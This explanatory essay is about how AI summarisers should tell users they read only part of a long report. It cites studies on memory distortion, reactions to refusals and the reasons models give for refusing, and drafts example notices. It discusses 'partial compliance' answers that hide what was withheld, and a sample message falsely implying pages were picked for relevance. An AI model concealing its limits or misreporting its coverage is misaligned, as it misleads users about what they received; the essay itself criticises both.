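Many products label their summaries as AI-generated but give no other warning. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether knowing that AI wrote a summary protects people from an error in it. Participants watched a 25-second animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, which had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. A day or two later they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. The researchers told some participants that AI had written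 it and others that a professional transcriber had. Participants then had to say which sign they had seen.

According to *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026), 83.6 percent of people who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read a misleading one. There were only two signs to choose from, so the second group did slightly worse than guessing, but they remembered most other details of the video well.

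The label made little difference. In *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, Хусаинов (2026) reports that among people who had read the wrong sign, 46.3 percent of those who believed AI wrote the summary chose correctly, compared with 43.4 percent of those who believed a person wrote it. These percentages fit groups of about 82 people each. With groups that small, the true difference could lie between 12 points in favour of the human label and 18 points in favour of the AI label, though even 18 points would undo less than half of the damage from the wrong summary.

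SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out that the researchers edited the error into the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model's own mistakes would have this effect. Other results are weaker. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who read a misleading summary recalled slightly more false details than people who read none, but the difference could have been due to chance. Talking with a misleading chatbot did more harm.

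A bare "AI-generated" label probably fails because it applies equally to every sentence. Readers learn that AI wrote the summary, but they get no reason to doubt the sign more than the colour of the car. The label also doesn't help them notice what the summary leaves out. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarise the animations, 19 of the 20 summaries omitted the collision, though this was a small sample based on only two clips.

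In the memory experiment, the summary overrode participants' memory of the original even though they had seen the original first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *First Impressions* that reading order does matter for opinions. They gave 278 people AI summaries of Amazon reviews and the reviews themselves, in varying order. Whatever people read first shaped their view of the product. Reviews could still change a view formed from a summary, but a summary could not change one formed from reviews. The two results seem to conflict, but the memory of a road sign seen a day earlier is probably easier to overwrite than an opinion formed minutes ago. An asylum official who reads the transcript on Monday and the summary on Wednesday may be closer to the participants in the memory experiment.

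Wang and colleagues also found that people often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them. A notice about a summary's limits should therefore probably come before it, although the experiment tested reviews, not notices.

### How people judge refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* is the largest of these experiments, with 480 people and 3,840 ratings. Participants imagined having a harmless or harmful reason for a request, read a chatbot's reply, and rated it on scales of 1 to 7. The reply either complied fully or took one of four other forms:

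- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that";
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal with an offer of related help;
- "partial compliance", a vague answer that seems cooperative but holds back the specifics.

People liked full compliance best, followed by partial compliance, which had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. Refusals that gave a reason came next, slightly ahead of those that offered an alternative, particularly for transparency. Flat refusals did worst. How well a reply matched people's expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than anything else measured, while their imagined reason for asking explained almost none of it.

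The experiment doesn't support keeping quiet about limits. The researchers told the model that wrote the vague answers not to mention any refusal or limitation. Participants therefore rated answers without being told what was missing, like someone who reads a fluent summary of a report without knowing that it covers only the first third. They were satisfied with these answers, but that doesn't show that hiding a limit is harmless. The finding that expectations matter is a better guide for document tools, because it suggests telling users about a length limit before they upload a file.

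All of these replies concerned safety. To apply the results to documents, a designer needs to separate refusals where the system cannot do something from those where, under its rules, it should not. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) makes this division by condensing a 16-category scheme that von Recum and colleagues published in 2024. The "should not" group covers developers' instructions, law, dangerous information, privacy and explicit material. The "cannot" group covers missing tools, missing skills, faulty requests and missing information. A truncated report fits best under missing information, although the user did supply the pages and the software dropped them.

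El Touny's essay also describes the confusion that follows when a product blurs the two. Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise a report and a magazine article about the use of AI in the Gaza war, citing "blocked content" without saying who had blocked it or why. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the same material. El Touny felt the refusal was closer to censorship than protection, and suggested that Copilot should have given the graphic and sensitive subject matter as the reason. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a vague message about content can raise suspicion as easily as one about length.

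In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the reasons models give for refusing requests. They sent 200 requests to 16 models, which refused 77 percent of the time. Of these refusals, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited the model's rules and 1 percent cited a lack of ability. The last figure is very weak evidence about long documents, because a safety classifier had labelled all 200 requests unsafe, and models are unlikely to cite a small context window when refusing such requests.

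The study is more useful as evidence that a company could audit its own models' refusals. Two people sorted 100 replies by the stated reason and agreed on every one, and an AI judge correctly identified the stated reason in 72 of the 77 refusals among them. But the reasons models state are unreliable, so an audit also has to compare them with the software's records.

### Four kinds of notice

A deployer has four main options, which it can combine. The comparison below is mostly inference, because the experiments above tested related wording rather than these notices.

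| Notice | Example | Closest evidence above |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | An AI label gave little or no protection against a false detail |
| Coverage statement | "The assistant read pages 1–400 of 1,200." | None direct |
| Page reference for each claim | "The council closed the road in May (p. 212)." | People who doubted an answer needed some way to check it |
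| Warning tied to length | "This file is too long for a complete summary." | Expectations strongly affected how people rated replies |

A general disclaimer is easy to add and always true, and it may help a new user who assumes that computers don't invent things. But it appears equally on answers about a two-page letter that the model read in full and a 1,200-page report that it left mostly unread, so it doesn't help users tell which answers are likely to be incomplete. EU law will also require accuracy figures for high-risk systems, and a general disclaimer would fall well short of that.

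A coverage statement is specific to the file, and the software can produce it from its own records without relying on the model to report what it read. It also helps with omissions because it shows which pages the summary could not have drawn on. The main risk is that people will mistake coverage for accuracy. They may see "33 percent read" as a poor score, but a model that reads selectively can still answer a narrow question correctly.

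A figure of 100 percent is more dangerous, because a model that receives every page can still leave whole chapters out of its summary. A system that uses hierarchical merging should tell users that it read the report in parts and wrote the summary from its own notes. For systems that use retrieval or selective reading, a list of the sections opened would be more informative than a total.

Page references give users who doubt a summary a way to check it, which officials in the Home Office pilot lacked. But a model can make up a reference or a quotation. Software can catch this by checking that the quoted words appear on the cited page, although a real quotation may still not support the claim. References also don't reveal omissions. Forty accurate references to pages 1 to 400 could make a summary look thorough even if it missed something important on page 900.

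A warning based on file length can appear before the user has spent time on the task, when it is still easy to split the file or choose another tool. But length only roughly predicts which answers partial reading will spoil. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions about long files. In 800, the user wants a specific fact, and partial reading spoils 40 of the answers. In the other 200, the user wants a summary, and partial reading spoils 120. A warning on every long file would be relevant to 160 of the 1,000 questions, or 16 percent. A warning only on summaries would be relevant to 120 of 200, or 60 percent, but would miss the 40 spoiled answers about specific facts.

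Warning fatigue, the habit of closing notices that are usually irrelevant, is therefore a reason to prefer the narrower rule. The 40 missed answers can get a quieter notice, such as a line of small text with the page range. It would be better to show the warning when the software records that it left pages out than to base it on length. A report needs a length warning only if it doesn't fit in the window, whether it has 300 pages or 1,200.

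Together, these arguments support putting a coverage statement on every answer drawn from part of a file, giving page references for the claims, and showing a prominent warning only when the request depends on pages the model didn't read. The general disclaimer can stay at the bottom of the screen, where it does little harm.

### Messages for a report read to page 400

Suppose a resident uploads a 1,200-page report on a flood and asks for a summary. The software has a length limit and passes only the first 400 pages to the model. The table of contents places the findings on responsibility at page 1,050. A vague message might read:

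> This is a large document. Some content may not be reflected in the results.

The message is accurate, but the resident can't tell from it whether the assistant missed a footnote or two thirds of the report. "May" is also too weak, because the software can detect that it left out 800 pages. The message gives no cause for the gap, so someone who distrusts the authorities can make one up.

A misleading message can be just as polite:

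> Here is a summary of your report, based on the 400 most relevant pages.

The number is correct, but nobody chose those pages for their relevance. The resident will reasonably conclude that the other 800 pages hold little of interest, although those pages contain the findings. This message is worse than no notice because it gives a careful reader the wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have asked.

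A good message could say:

> The assistant read pages 1–400 of this 1,200-page report. It did not read the rest, because the report is too long for it to take in at once. This limit depends on length, not content. The findings on responsibility begin on page 1,050, so this summary does not include them. It may also miss points on the pages the assistant did read. You can ask for pages 401–800 next.

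| Choice | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Page numbers, not "33%" | A percentage looks like a score, and page numbers show where to look | Inferred |
| "Did not read", not "I'm not sure" | People tend to discard answers that open with doubt, including correct ones | Reaction to doubt tested on short answers; use here inferred |
| Notice placed above the summary | What people read first shapes their view | Tested with product reviews; use here inferred |
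| Length named as the cause | Without a reason, readers may suspect censorship | Explained refusals tested for safety requests; use here inferred |
| "May also miss points" | Readers might take pages read for pages summarised correctly | Inferred |
| A next step | Doubt alone did not lead people to better answers | Tested on quiz questions; use here inferred |

If there is little room on the screen, the first two sentences matter most. The sentence that rules out content as the cause must appear only when the software has checked that no filter acted on the answer. If a company showed it automatically, it would eventually appear when a filter had removed something, and users would then have good reason to disbelieve the message everywhere else.

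The software also has to give the model the page range. Otherwise the notice may say that the assistant read 400 pages while the answer below it says that the report blames nobody.

A content filter needs its own message. Suppose that the filter blocks the model's summary of pages 212 to 230, where witnesses describe how people died:

> A content rule blocked the summary of pages 212–230, which describe deaths and injuries. The length of the report did not cause this. You can open those pages yourself or ask us to review the decision. The rest of the summary is below.

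"Blocked" shows that the system applied a rule. "Could not process" would suggest a technical limit, and the resident might waste an hour splitting the file into smaller parts. Naming the type of content shows that the rule concerns injuries and not the council's conduct. People could not make that distinction when ChatGPT's answers about the Epstein files vanished. The message omits the words that triggered the filter because they could help someone evade it. In some cases even the category may reveal too much, but the message should still state that a content rule was the cause. Linking to the original pages is sensible here because the resident already has them.

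In this example both limits apply, so the resident should see both messages. Merging them into "We could not complete this request because of its length or content" would save space but leave her to guess whether the length, the content or both caused the problem. If the records don't show what caused the failure, the message should say that the assistant could not finish and that the company doesn't know why.

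### How a deployer could test its notices

A deployer could replace most of this inference with evidence by running an inexpensive experiment. It could give every participant the same summary of the flood report's first 400 pages, with no notice, one of the four notices, or the full message above. It would then ask whether the report says who was responsible, and offer "yes", "no" and "I can't tell from this" as answers. "I can't tell from this" is correct, and the share who choose "no" measures how many people wrongly assume that something missing from the summary is also missing from the rest of the report.

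The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The test would need about 170 people in each of the six groups, or about 1,000 in all, if half of the people with no notice wrongly answered "no" and a notice cut this to 35 percent. The same people should also judge a correct statement from page 12, because a notice could make them distrust correct statements too. Measuring warning fatigue would need a longer trial that counts how often users open the missing pages in the first week and in the tenth.

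Satisfaction scores would be a bad way to choose the best message. People in the refusal experiment gave good ratings to vague answers that never mentioned their limits, and the message about the 400 most relevant pages might well get the highest score.
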